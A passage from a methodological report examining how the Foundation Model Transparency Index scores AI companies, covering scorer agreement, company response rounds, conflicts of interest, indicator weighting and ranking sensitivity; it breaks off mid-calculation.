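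If every indicator were equally clear, about four in a hundred would have four or more disputes across the thirteen companies by chance. An indicator with three disputes may therefore be fine. Six or more would almost never happen by chance, so an indicator with that many needs rewriting.

It is also doubtful whether another team would reach the same scores. In the nearest thing to a test, the critics at EleutherAI rescored BLOOMZ and gave it 85 percent, compared with the index team's 53. Scoring noise of about two points cannot explain the 32-point difference. The critics had a stake in the result, but their reasons are specific enough to check.

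Two scorers can agree on a wrong score if both miss the same evidence. The index marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, but critics found this information in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation linked to. If neither scorer had opened that paper, both would have given a zero.

Other differences came from interpreting the rules differently. According to the critics, BLOOMZ wrongly lost at least seven points because the scorers did not accept its licence as a statement of permitted uses and behaviour. Two members of the same team may agree every time on such a question because they share an interpretation that outsiders reject.

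The published agreement rates also apply only to draft scores. Companies later got those scores changed by far more than the typical scoring error, so high agreement between scorers does not guarantee that either the draft or the final score is accurate.

In a footnote to the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team, but the 2025 scorers were again team members. Outsiders would need training. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes one approach, in which each of the 32 annotators first had to score at least 95 percent on a 100-item test. Such a test should include disputed cases from earlier editions, with the reasons for each decision, because outsiders may otherwise pass by getting the obvious cases right. If they pass and still score companies differently, the written rules probably leave out something the team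 knows.

### What to publish

Most of what a reader needs would fit in one spreadsheet, with one row per indicator for each company. Each row would give the two scorers' first scores, the score they agreed on, the reason for any disagreement and the final score. The team already produces nearly all of this information.

Anyone could use such a file to calculate agreement by indicator, company and domain, and to compare the two scorers' totals. With 10.6 disputes per company, those totals would typically differ by about 3.3 points if neither scorer was stricter than the other, and by 10.6 if the same scorer was stricter in every dispute. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would a company's score depend heavily on who had read its report. If the scorers changed from company to company, the file would also need a code for each scorer.

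Scorers could label each disagreement with its reason, such as "missed evidence", "unclear rule" or "slip". An indicator with many disagreements labelled "unclear rule" should be reworded before the next edition, while one with many labelled "missed evidence" may only need a better list of places to look.

*Protection Is Not One Event* comes close to this standard. It reports agreement field by field, and a script recalculates the main rate from the recorded scores. Fifteen text fields show a kappa of 1.00, but the study does not count this as evidence of independent agreement because the annotators had entered that text by consensus. The same caution applies to any index whose scorers discuss a case before both have written down a score.

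## Letting companies contest their scores

Before the FMTI team publishes its scores, it sends each company a draft and invites objections. A company knows its own documents better than the scorers do, so it can point to a page they missed. But it also wants a high score, so the team has to use the company's knowledge without letting that interest sway the scoring.

In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues sent each company the 100 indicators and their definitions, with a score, a source and a justification for each indicator. Companies had two business weeks to reply and could cite only information public by September 15, 2023. The team promised to keep the correspondence private. All ten companies replied, and all but Google and AI21 Labs contested particular scores. The team left most of the contested scores unchanged.

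The 2024 round took several weeks of emails and video meetings. A company could now disclose new information to justify a different score. Each company then checked its final report and approved its release. Bommasani and colleagues don't report separately how many points companies gained in this round. They attribute 14.2 points to new information, but that figure covers the whole process, including the reports that companies wrote before scoring began.

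In 2025 the team sent drafts to all thirteen companies, including the six that had not written reports. Companies had one week to send a first reply, and many continued the discussion by email or in online meetings. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19 points.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Two business weeks | Several weeks | One week for a first reply, then further discussion |
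| Evidence companies could use | Only what was public by September 15, 2023 | Old and new disclosures | Old and new disclosures |
| Indicators per company | 8.75 contested | No figure | 18.9 updated |
| Average gain in points | 1.25 | No figure | 9.71 |
| Points gained per indicator | 0.14 | No figure | 0.51 |

The 2023 averages cover the eight companies that contested scores. The last row and all other calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report.

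### What the gains measure

Because of the 2023 cut-off, a company could not raise its score by publishing more, but only if the scorers had missed something or misapplied a rule. The average gain of 1.25 points therefore roughly measures how much too low the draft scores were, at least where companies noticed the errors.

The 2025 gain of 9.71 points combines such corrections with changes in what companies disclosed and a few scores that the team changed for consistency. A zero could be correct in July and out of date by September because the company had supplied the missing figure in between. Wan and colleagues do not report how much each cause contributed, so the larger gain does not mean that the scorers had become less accurate.

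Some replies fall between a correction and a new disclosure. OpenAI's only new information in the 2024 edition was about detecting machine-generated content. It explained that it had withdrawn its detection tool for inaccuracy and that its commitments covered only audio and images or video. This gave readers an explicit answer, though OpenAI's practice had not changed. Its total score rose by one point from the year before.

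The gains per indicator in 2023 and 2025 also need to be compared with care, because objecting to a score is different from updating an answer. In 2023 the eight companies contested 70 scores and gained a net ten points, or one point for every seven objections. If the team also lowered some scores, it must have raised more than ten. In 2025 companies gained about one point for every two indicators they updated. A company might update an answer that had already earned its point, or add a detail and still not earn it.

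Companies choose which scores to contest, presumably the ones they think they can change, so neither ratio is an error rate for the whole index. The other 930 scores in 2023 may have contained fewer errors, or errors that nobody had a reason to mention.

The 2025 average gain of 9.71 points also appears to leave out some companies. Scores are whole numbers, so the changes for all thirteen companies must add up to a whole number. A total of 126 points would average 9.69 and 127 would average 9.77, so thirteen companies cannot average 9.71. Seven companies that gained a total of 68 points would average 9.71, and no other number of companies up to thirteen fits. Seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, so the figure probably describes them.

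If it does, those seven companies averaged 44 points in the draft and 54 in the final version. The scorers' draft award rate would then be nearer 35 percent than 31, and Cohen's kappa for 2025 would be about 0.77, within the range estimated earlier. The seven companies' final average was 29 points above the average for the other six, and up to a third of this gap arose during the response round. That share would be smaller if the other six also gained points.

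AI21 Labs's score shows how much the round can affect a ranking. The company finished 20 points ahead of Anthropic, a gap far too wide to be explained by disagreement between scorers. But its draft score was 47, one point above Anthropic's final score. AI21 may well have earned the lead by publishing facts that Anthropic withheld, but the 20-point gap doesn't measure how open the two companies were before the team sent out its drafts.

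### Errors that nobody reports

A company has every reason to contest a zero that should be a one, and no reason to contest a one that should be a zero. Suppose that scorers get 5 percent of indicators wrong in each direction, and that a company which replies finds and corrects every undeserved zero:

| | Correct score | Draft score | Score after replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that discloses a lot | 80 | 77 | 81 |
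| Company that discloses little | 20 | 23 | 24 |

The first company deserves 80 of 100 points. The scorers miss four of those points and wrongly award one of the other 20, so it gets 77. Its reply brings the total much closer to 80. The second company starts with one undeserved zero and four undeserved points, so its total is three points too high. When it gets the zero corrected, fewer of its individual scores are wrong, but its total is now four points too high.

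Replying gains the more open company four points and the other only one. If scorers' errors are as common as this example assumes, a company that discloses a lot therefore loses more by not replying. In 2023 undeserved zeros were probably more common than undeserved points, because people searching for a page are more likely to miss it than to imagine it. That makes one-sided correction less harmful, but the team's policy of rounding up half-points makes it more harmful.

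Meta probably kept an undeserved point for data size in 2025 because it had no reason to tell the scorers that its answer lacked the required breakdown.

The team can look for such errors itself. After the companies replied in 2023, Bommasani and colleagues verified all the scores again, including those nobody had contested. It takes less work to recheck a random sample of awarded points, preferably with people who did not award them. If the team rechecked 200 of the 529 points from 2025 and found ten undeserved, the best estimate would be 26 undeserved points overall, or two per company. The true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 percent. The team should correct the errors it finds and also publish the estimate, because the points outside the sample will contain errors too.

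A company has no motive to contest a score that is too generous, but its competitors do. A team could publish the draft reports for two weeks and let anyone with evidence challenge a point. This would probably catch some generous scores, though rivals could also use it to waste each other's time.

### Who argues and who stays silent

A large company can assign lawyers, engineers and policy staff to the work, while a small one may have only one person to spare. But the 2025 results give little sign that staff numbers decided the outcome. Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google and two at AI21 Labs, yet AI21 gained more than any other company. This evidence is weak because the people thanked may have helped at any stage, and Google may have had less that it was willing to add.

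Persistence could still matter where a rule is vague. A company that holds three meetings with the scorers learns more about what they will accept than one that sends a single email. Forrester, a research firm that scores competing technology vendors, limits how much feedback vendors may give on their scorecards. It can ask a vendor to shorten its comments, or delay answering a long list until after publication. A strict cap would not suit a transparency index, because a company with 25 real errors in its report should be able to correct all of them. It would be better to require the same short form for every objection, stating the indicator, the passage and the part of the rule that the passage meets.

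A low score is harder to interpret when the company does not reply. All ten companies replied in 2023, but in 2025 Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI apparently did not. These four have the lowest scores in the index. They may disclose the least, but the team may also have missed something that the companies would have pointed out in a reply.

A rough test is to add the average gain of 9.71 points to each of the four companies' scores. Alibaba would then move from tenth place to seventh, just ahead of OpenAI, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI would remain the bottom three. Those three would therefore probably have ranked low even if they had taken part, but Alibaba's rank depends more on whether it did.

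Readers need to know which companies replied. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their contribution to sustainable development, marks each one as engaged or not engaged. Under its *Company engagement process*, a company counts as engaged once it opens the online portal that holds its draft, even if it never comments. A company that checked every answer and agreed with the draft therefore gets the same label as one that only opened the page. Three labels would be more useful: "no reply", "read the draft", and "contested or added information", the last with the number of indicators involved.

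### Whether the round is worth having

The 2023 round caught few errors, about one net point per company, and it missed some, so a zero that a company doesn't contest may still be wrong. Hugging Face was one of the eight companies that contested scores, but its model, BLOOMZ, kept a mistaken zero for computer ownership that the EleutherAI critics later found. An open collaboration had built the model, so the people at Hugging Face may not have known every document either.

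The better definitions probably mattered more than the ten points. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies often objected because they had misunderstood an indicator or the scorers' reasons, and the team improved the wording in response. A clearer definition helps in scoring every company, in later editions as well. Objections can also reveal a problem with the scale. In 2024 several companies asked for "not applicable" on questions that did not suit their business, but the team could not give it because the scale allowed only 0 or 1.

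New disclosures benefit the public whatever they do to the ranking. For example, a company might publish its energy use because its draft score for that was zero. But some disclosures are worth less than others. In 2024 the average score for data labour was 50 percent, partly because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. The average among the other eleven was 36 percent.

A designer should keep the response round, because without it the index would publish mistakes that a company could have quickly corrected. The designer should also record what happens in the round, given the gains and biases described above.

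### Safeguards

A fixed cut-off date for evidence holds every company to the same test and prevents companies from raising a zero by writing a new policy. However, scores can be out of date by the time they are published. Ranking Digital Rights used a cut-off of August 2024 for its 2025 index of technology companies. X, formerly Twitter, published a transparency report the next month, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) explains in a footnote that this was too late to count. The report had been public for about seven months when the index appeared in April 2025. X fell from first place to seventh in that index, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025).

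Index designers who want to encourage new disclosures can publish two totals. One would count only what was public at the cut-off, after correcting the scorers' errors, and the other would add what companies disclosed later. Scorers would need to record when each piece of evidence became public. Readers could then see whether a gain like AI21's came from evidence the scorers had missed or from new disclosures.

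In 2025, companies had a week to send their first reply, but discussions with some of them went on much longer. A common closing date would be fairer. If one company asks what a rule means, the team should send the answer to all of them, as a public body does when a bidder asks about a contract.

Whenever the team reinterprets a rule, it has to recheck every company's answer to that indicator. Suppose Amazon had persuaded the team to read two rules more generously, and Google had given similar answers without complaining. Without a recheck, Amazon would have caught up with Google at 41 points, although neither had disclosed anything more.

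Ranking Digital Rights has a separate stage for checking that scores are consistent across companies. In its *2019 research process*, researchers compared all companies' scores on each indicator twice, once before the companies saw their results and once after. Its *2020 Research Process* kept only the later check. If a team can do only one, the later check is the better choice, because companies' objections can create inconsistencies that an earlier check would miss. An early check still has some value, since companies are less likely to object to drafts that are already consistent.

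In 2024, the FMTI team checked scores for consistency before companies replied, but in 2025 it was still changing scores for consistency after they replied. With a fixed final check, such changes would depend less on someone happening to notice a discrepancy.

**Publishing the changes.** The final reports since 2024 show where a company disclosed something useful that still fell short of a point. Readers also need the draft scores and the reason for each change. An entry in such a record might look like this (the company and its answers are invented):

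| Indicator | Draft | Final | Reason for the change | Other companies rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 0 | 1 | Scorers missed a page | No |
| Energy use | 0 | 1 | Company supplied a new figure | No |
| Model stages | 0 | 1 | Team reinterpreted the rule | Yes, two scores changed |
| Data size | 1 | 0 | Team's own check found no breakdown | Yes, no scores changed |

The team can publish the record without the correspondence, since companies may be franker about what they can release if the discussion is private. A few final scores lower than the draft scores would also show that the team looks for undeserved points.

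Some mistakes are found only after the results are published. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Appeals process for the 2026 benchmark results* gives a company four weeks to argue that the researchers overlooked public information or miscalculated its score. The company must name the indicator, provide evidence and explain its request, and the Alliance tells it whether the appeal will go ahead and why. Companies that ignored the draft cannot appeal. That rule gives them a reason to reply on time, but it can also leave known errors in the results. An index meant for the public should correct errors regardless of who reports them or when they are reported.

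### Conflicts of interest

During a response round, team members decide whether to accept a company's arguments, so their ties to that company matter. The FMTI team's published list of such ties includes Kevin Klyman's move to Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues report that Klyman moved after the scores were final and took no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

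These are sensible steps, and Google's score of 41 shows no sign of favour. It was six points lower than in 2024, although the indicators had changed. But the response round took place in August and September, shortly before the job began, and Wan and colleagues do not say when Klyman and Google first discussed the job. A stronger rule would require members to stop working on a company's scores as soon as they start discussing a job with it, and to publish that date.

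Outsiders also can't easily check when the scores became final, because the published timeline places final scoring between September and December, in the same stage as writing the paper and releasing the results. Posting a dated copy of the scores when they became final would have removed the doubt. Bommasani had no financial tie to any of the companies, but co-led the project and so was not an outside reviewer.

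Other ties are older or less direct. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. In 2023 Longpre also worked on projects connected with BigCode, the collaboration behind the top-scoring model in the 2024 edition. Percy Liang consulted for Microsoft until May 2023, a year before the index first scored that company.

The Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Wan and colleagues state that these relationships did not affect the scores. Disclosing the partnerships alerts readers to possible bias but doesn't show whether the scores were affected.

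To test it, the team could ask two outsiders to rescore IBM and Writer, the two highest-scoring companies in 2025, from their published reports. Each outsider would make 200 decisions. If they lowered IBM's score by much more than Writer's, the team would need to find out why. The team could also publish which members scored each company and which handled its objections. Nobody with a tie to a company would be assigned either task for that company.

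## Weighting the indicators and adding them up

When the response round closes, each FMTI company has 100 final scores of 0 or 1, and the team adds them up. A plain count may look like a way to avoid choosing weights, but it sets every weight at one point. It also sets a weight for each subject, which is easier to see if the formula groups the indicators:

score = 100 × (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₖSₖ)

Each S is the share of a group's points that the company earned, and each W is that group's weight. The weights add up to 1. In a plain count, a group's weight is its number of indicators divided by the total number, so in 2025 upstream counts for 34 percent of the score, model for 30 and downstream for 36. IBM earned 34 of 34 points upstream, 28 of 30 for the model and 33 of 36 downstream. That gives 100 × (0.34 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.933 + 0.36 × 0.917) = 95, the same as counting. (Calculations in this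 section are this report's own unless the text names a source.)

The same applies to smaller groups. Data acquisition has 12 indicators, compute has 9 and training methods have 3, so a company's account of where it got its data counts four times as much as its account of how it trained the model. Weights also change whenever the team edits the list:

| Subject | Points in 2023 | Points in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
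| Data, all questions | 21 | 20 |
| Data, questions about the people who produce it | 7 | 3 |
| Compute | 7 | 9 |
| Training methods | 4 | 3 |
| The model's risks, limitations and trustworthiness | 12 | 5 |

The team merged three groups of questions into the 2025 group on risks, which cut the weight given to risks by more than half. To keep the old weight, the team would have had to make each of the five remaining indicators worth 2.4 points.

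Splitting has the opposite effect. If a designer splits one indicator in a list of *n* into *m* parts, its share of the total rises from 1/*n* to *m*/(*n* + *m* − 1). The 2025 indicator on data workers covers their pay, location and protections. If the team split it into three, the list would grow from 100 indicators to 102, and those facts would count for 2.9 percent of the score instead of 1 percent, although the team would be asking for nothing new.

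Bommasani and colleagues describe weighting indicators as one of the simplifying decisions behind any index, and promise to discuss the shortcomings of their own weighting. Their list of limitations covers binary scoring, generous scoring and gaming, but not weights.

An indicator's influence on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Every company in 2025 earned the points for a change log, terms of use, permitted users and permitted uses, and none earned the points for train-test overlap or reproducible tests of mitigations. Those six indicators carry 6 percent of the weight but don't affect any company's rank. Wan and colleagues report standard deviations of 9.9 points for upstream, 6.2 for the model and 8.8 for downstream. Because companies that do well in one domain mostly do well in the others, roughly 25 percent of the spread in total scores comes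 from the model domain, 35 percent from downstream and 40 percent from upstream, which carries only 34 percent of the weight.

### Correlated indicators

The compute group shows what happens when indicators move together. The published scores are detailed enough to work out who earned each point:

| Compute indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | IBM, Writer |
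| Compute including experiments | IBM, Writer |
| Energy use | IBM, Writer |
| Water use | IBM, Writer |
| Carbon emissions | IBM, Writer, Meta |
| Duration | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |
| Division of compute between teams | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek |
| Hardware | IBM, Writer, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs |
| Compute provider | Nine companies |

The same eleven companies missed the first four points, and ten of them also missed the carbon point. The correlation is 1 between the compute and energy indicators, 0.78 between energy and carbon, and only 0.28 between energy and the compute provider.

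A group of correlated indicators has more influence than its number of points implies. If the nine compute indicators were unrelated, companies' compute scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. It is actually 3.0, because two companies earn every point and most of the others earn one or none.

Whether this is double counting depends on why the indicators move together. IBM derived four of its answers from one count of GPU-hours, which suggests double counting. But these figures serve different readers. Someone planning a power grid needs the energy figure and has little use for the number of arithmetic operations.

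Some correlation is desirable, since uncorrelated indicators probably don't measure a single concept. An independent reviewer checked the correlations between indicators in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which compares how 135 countries govern AI. The reviewer treated a correlation above 0.92 as too strong and one below 0.30 as suspiciously weak. By that standard, the FMTI's indicators on compute, energy and water use are redundant.

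A designer could keep all four perfectly correlated indicators in the published table but make each worth a quarter of a point. In 2025 this would have cut IBM's and Writer's leads over everyone else by three points and changed no other comparison. But the correlation comes from thirteen companies in one year. If a law required developers to publish their energy use, many might do so but still withhold their compute, and a quarter of a point would then be too little for either indicator. It would be safer to base such weights on how the answers can be calculated from one another than on one year's correlations.

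### Equal weight for each domain or subdomain

Giving each FMTI domain a third of the score would change little, because the three are already close in size. An upstream point would count as 0.98 points, a model point as 1.11 and a downstream point as 0.93.

Equal weights for subdomains would matter more. The 2025 edition has 19 subdomains, so each would carry about 5.3 points. Each of the 12 indicators on data acquisition would be worth 0.44 points, while each of the two indicators under "other resources", the organization chart and the cost of the model, would be worth 2.6 points. The organization chart would then count six times as much as the sources of licensed data, which is hard to justify.

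Under this scheme, a subject such as compute keeps the same weight however many questions the team splits it into, so the team can add a useful question without changing the balance between subjects. But a subject's weight then depends on how many subdomains it is divided into. The 2023 edition had separate subdomains for risks, limitations and trustworthiness, which would have received three shares of the total, while the single subdomain that replaced them in 2025 would receive one.

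Wan and colleagues already publish something close to this, giving each company's percentage for 15 of the larger subdomains and a simple average of the 15. Anthropic's average is 52 percent, higher than its total of 46, because it does best in subdomains with few indicators, such as acceptable use.

### Weights chosen by experts

An alternative to equal weights is to ask experts to set them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* gives 60 percent of the score to government policy on AI, 10 percent to civil society engagement, and 30 percent to enabling conditions such as the rule of law. These weights come from an exercise for the first edition, in which each member of the core team divided 100 points among the parts of the index. The exercise gave 80 points to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors. It had no share for enabling conditions, so the present 30 percent rests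 on the team's later judgement.

Explaining the weights lets critics challenge them. Adeleke and colleagues state openly their assumption that government action is the main driver of responsible AI and that the rest plays a supporting part. They weight civil society at 10 percent partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data vary in quality across countries. A reader can't tell how much of the low weight reflects importance and how much reflects poor data. They hope to raise the weight as the data improve, which could change a country's score even if nothing in the country had changed.

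Setting explicit weights at the top level of an index can also give individual indicators unequal weights that are not stated. Adeleke and colleagues describe all their indicators as equally weighted, but this is true only within each cell of their framework. A policy indicator on labour shares its cell with two others and is worth 4 percent of the total. One on trust and safety shares its cell with three others and is worth 3 percent. A civil society indicator is alone in its cell and is worth 2 percent.

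The *AI Transparency Atlas* puts most weight on safety:

| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risk | 20% |
| Model data | 15% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

The two largest sections cover subjects such as jailbreaks, deception, and chemical and biological weapons. Energy use is worth 1 percent of the total. The paper argues that safety disclosures matter most to those who govern AI, and that treating all fields alike hides the most serious gaps. This explains the general direction of the weights but not the individual numbers. For instance, it doesn't explain why jailbreaks get four points and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, get only one.

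The evidence for hidden gaps is weaker than it looks, because the number of points lost in a field depends on how many points the field is worth. The 50 models in the paper lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety, and safety is described as the area with the largest deficits. Each of these fields is worth four points, so the models could lose up to 200 points on it. Energy is worth one point, so they could lose at most 50. The percentage of available points lost is a fairer comparison, and it is 74 percent for deception, 62 percent for hallucinations and 58 percent for child safety. These gaps are large and visible without any weights.

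The same paper gives xAI about 80 percent, while the FMTI gave it 14 out of 100. The weights can't explain this gap, because xAI earned no FMTI points for risks or model mitigations, and putting more weight on those subjects would have lowered its score further. The difference must come from the questions, the scorers and the documents. The *Atlas* covers newer models, including Grok 4.1, whose model card concentrates on refusals and dangerous uses.

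Companies can also use the weights to decide where to put their effort. The *Atlas* acknowledges that developers could fill in the heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest, though it says that its demand for detail and comparisons with other developers may limit this.

A panel of experts would not necessarily settle the weights, because experts disagree about what belongs in the index at all. Lambert and colleagues complained that the FMTI's weights favoured things companies can easily do on paper. They estimated that a project that prioritised open data, open models and open evaluation could score as low as 30 percent. They also denied that writing about possible harms is a form of transparency, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The *Atlas* gives nearly half its weight to material that these critics might give none, so averaging the two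 views would produce a weight that neither side accepts.

### Weights derived from the scores

Statistical methods are meant to replace human judgment in choosing weights. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the weighted sum of indicators on which the companies differ most. Indicators that rise and fall together contribute most to this sum, so applying the method to the FMTI would tend to give the compute indicators high weights because they are redundant. Train-test overlap would get no weight, because every company scored zero on it.

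Another method gives more weight to rarer disclosures. If an indicator's weight is the share of companies that failed it, energy use gets 0.85 and the compute provider gets 0.31. Train-test overlap now gets 1, the highest possible weight. So two reasonable methods give the same indicator completely different weights, and neither reflects why a reader would want the information. A disclosure may be rare because it would hurt the company, or because few people have asked for it.

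Thirteen companies are also too few to estimate 100 weights reliably, and IBM and Writer differ so much from the rest that they would largely determine the result.

Statistics are more useful for checking weights than for setting them. The reviewer of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* found that the fairness indicator correlated at 0.93 with its dimension's score, while the environmental impact indicator correlated at 0.70. This suggested a lower weight for fairness and a higher one for environmental impact. Adeleke and colleagues kept the weights equal because they wanted a simple index they could explain. That seems reasonable, and they published the finding so that readers can disagree.

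### Weights chosen by the reader

A website can let visitors set the weights themselves, as the OECD does with its Better Life Index of living conditions. This suits transparency well because people want the information for different purposes. DeepSeek outscores Anthropic by 31 percent to 13 for a reader who cares only about data acquisition and compute, weighted equally, but Anthropic leads by 70 percent to 20 for one who cares only about risks and model mitigations, also weighted equally.

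Most visitors will probably leave the sliders at their initial settings, so the designer still has to choose and defend the default weights. Companies can also search for weights that make them look good and advertise the result. The team should keep one official set of weights, fixed before scoring begins, and require anyone who quotes a different total to state the weights they used.

Some comparisons barely depend on the weights. OpenAI earned two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting data, while Anthropic earned 13 that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could come out ahead only if a reader gave those two indicators more total weight than the other 13. A page listing these differences for any two companies would be more informative than a slider for adjusting the weights.

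### Arithmetic and geometric means

All the schemes so far add the parts together, so a company can make up for silence in one domain by publishing more in another. With equal weights for the three domains, this is the arithmetic mean:

arithmetic mean = (U + M + D) ÷ 3

U, M and D are the percentages of points earned upstream, for the model and downstream. The geometric mean multiplies them instead and takes the cube root:

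geometric mean = ∛(U × M × D)

The two are equal when the three percentages are equal. The more uneven the percentages, the further the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic one, and a single zero makes it zero. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points in 2025, so both would score zero overall. The table compares Mistral with three other companies, using domain scores worked out from the published totals and subdomain percentages:

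| Company | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9% | 57% | 72% | 45.9 | 33.1 |
| Meta | 21% | 40% | 33% | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Mistral | 0% | 20% | 33% | 17.8 | 0 |
| xAI | 3% | 17% | 22% | 13.9 | 10.3 |

Anthropic's lead over Meta shrinks from about 15 points to 3 because Anthropic publishes a lot about how people use its model but very little about how it built the model.

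If the index is meant to show whether a company is open about every subject, a geometric mean suits it better than a sum, because information about one subject can't replace information about another. A writer who wants to know whether a developer trained on pirated books won't find the answer in its usage policy, however detailed.

The geometric mean makes a company's score depend heavily on the first point in its weakest domain. xAI overtakes Mistral because of a single upstream point, which it earned by disclosing that it trained the model on its own computers. If Mistral had named its compute provider, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 12.5, and a second upstream point would have added only 3.3 more. Each point would have added about one to the arithmetic mean. Scoring mistakes therefore distort the geometric mean most when they affect that first point. The index team compiled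 the reports on both Mistral and Midjourney, so one page that the searchers missed could account for either company's zero.

Zeros were common in 2023 too. Bommasani and colleagues found that AI21 Labs, Inflection and Amazon earned none of the 32 upstream points. A geometric mean would have given all three an overall score of zero, although AI21's total was 25 and Amazon's was 12.

To get around the problem, Adeleke and colleagues tested adding 50 to each pillar score before taking the geometric mean, then subtracting 50 from the result. The same treatment gives Mistral 16.3 and xAI 13.4, close to their arithmetic means, and puts Mistral ahead of xAI again. Adding and subtracting 1 instead gives Mistral 8.0 and xAI 10.7. The order of the two companies therefore depends on an arbitrary constant.

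Even with the added 50, geometric means moved countries' ranks more than any other change Adeleke and colleagues tried. They kept the arithmetic mean, partly because many governments have only begun to make AI policy and have zeros in several areas. They limit compensation with a penalty instead. If a government uses one AI system that the index classes as an unacceptable risk, its total is multiplied by 0.96, and the multiplier falls to 0.90 for four or more such systems. Good scores elsewhere can't fully offset the penalty, and readers can see both the original total and the deduction.

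A transparency index could borrow this by taking, say, 5 percent off the total of any company that earns less than a tenth of the points in a domain. That rule also has a sharp cutoff, but a scoring mistake there would lower Mistral's total by less than one point instead of twelve. An arithmetic total with a visible deduction seems better for an index with as many zeros as the FMTI.

### When to publish a profile instead of a total

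A profile lists a company's scores by domain or subdomain without combining them. It loses less information than a total, but companies will quote their highest scores. If the team publishes no total, someone else will probably add up the scores using weights that nobody has examined.

A total does little harm when the domains rank companies the same way. IBM has the highest score in all three, so it comes first under any domain weights and with either kind of mean. In the middle of the ranking, the order often changes from one domain to another. Wan and colleagues put seven companies in a middle group, with totals from 26 to 46. Anthropic has the highest total of the seven but earned 3 of the 34 upstream points, while Meta, near the bottom of the group, earned 7. The order of these companies by total mostly reflects how many questions the team wrote about each subject.

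The team could therefore publish totals for the whole list but rank only the broad groups, and show profiles for the companies within each group. It should withhold a company's total if it could not properly examine one of the domains, for example because most of the documents were in a language that no scorer could read. Scoring that domain as zero would count the team's missing evidence against the company.

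## Testing whether the ranking depends on the choices made

Whichever weights a team chooses, it has to check whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola described the standard two-part method in 2005 in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. In an uncertainty analysis, the team varies all its choices together and reports a range of ranks for each company. In a sensitivity analysis, it works out which choices caused the ranks to change.

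None of the three FMTI editions appears to include such a test. Bommasani and colleagues and Wan and colleagues break the scores down by subject, type of company and pairs of companies, but neither paper recomputes the ranking with other weights or indicators. The papers do check a few averages. In 2025, for example, the team recalculated the average for American companies without IBM and got 36.5, still above the Chinese companies' average of 29.

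Anyone can run the missing tests, because Stanford HAI's GitHub repository for the index includes each company's score on each indicator. The recalculations below are original to this report and use the percentages and indicator tables in the two papers, along with the published share of indicators on which each pair of companies scored the same.

### Changing one choice

The simplest test changes one choice and keeps the rest. If each of the three domains counts for a third of the 2025 score, the only change in the ranking is that xAI passes Midjourney by a twentieth of a point. Replacing the sum with a geometric mean of the domains changes the ranking more. Google overtakes Anthropic, and OpenAI falls from 7th to 10th because it earned only one upstream point.

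The published average of 15 large subdomains gives each subdomain the same weight and also leaves out the 11 indicators in the four smallest subdomains (data processing, training methods, other resources and accountability), so it does not test the weights alone. The table separates the two changes by first counting the remaining 89 indicators equally. Its fourth ranking uses only the 30 indicators on data acquisition, data properties, compute and model information, which might suit a reader who wants to know how companies build their models.

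| Company | Published | 89 indicators | 15 subdomains, equal weights | 30 indicators | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4–8 |
| Google | 5 | 5= | 6 | 7 | 5–7 |
| Amazon | 6 | 5= | 5 | 9 | 5–9 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10= | 7–10 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4= | 4–9 |
| Meta | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4= | 4–9 |
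| Alibaba | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6–10 |
| Mistral | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12= | 11–12 |
| Midjourney | 12= | 12= | 13 | 12= | 12–13 |
| xAI | 12= | 12= | 12 | 10= | 10–12 |

The 15-subdomain average breaks the tie at the bottom and otherwise swaps only two pairs, Amazon with Google and Meta with DeepSeek. Meta passes DeepSeek because the average omits 11 indicators, on which DeepSeek earned 5 of its 32 points and Meta earned none. Without those indicators, Meta leads by 31 to 27 before any weights change. Google earned 6 points on the same indicators and Amazon earned 4, so omitting them leaves the two tied at 35. Equal subdomain weights then put Amazon ahead by 42.3 percent to 39.6 percent.

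Ranking companies on only the 30 indicators about building models changes the middle of the order much more. Anthropic earned 4 of these points and falls to 8th, while DeepSeek and Meta earned 10 each and rise to joint 4th. Google has 5, Amazon 3 and OpenAI 1. This ranking covers less than the full index, so it doesn't show that the published order is wrong, but the published order would mislead a reader who wants to know how companies build their models.

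### Finding the weight that reverses a lead

Counting only 30 indicators is an extreme change. It is often more useful to calculate how far a weight has to move before two companies tie. Suppose the company that is behind overall does better on one group of indicators, by a share *a* of that group's points, while the leader does better on everything else by a share *b*. They tie when the group's weight is:

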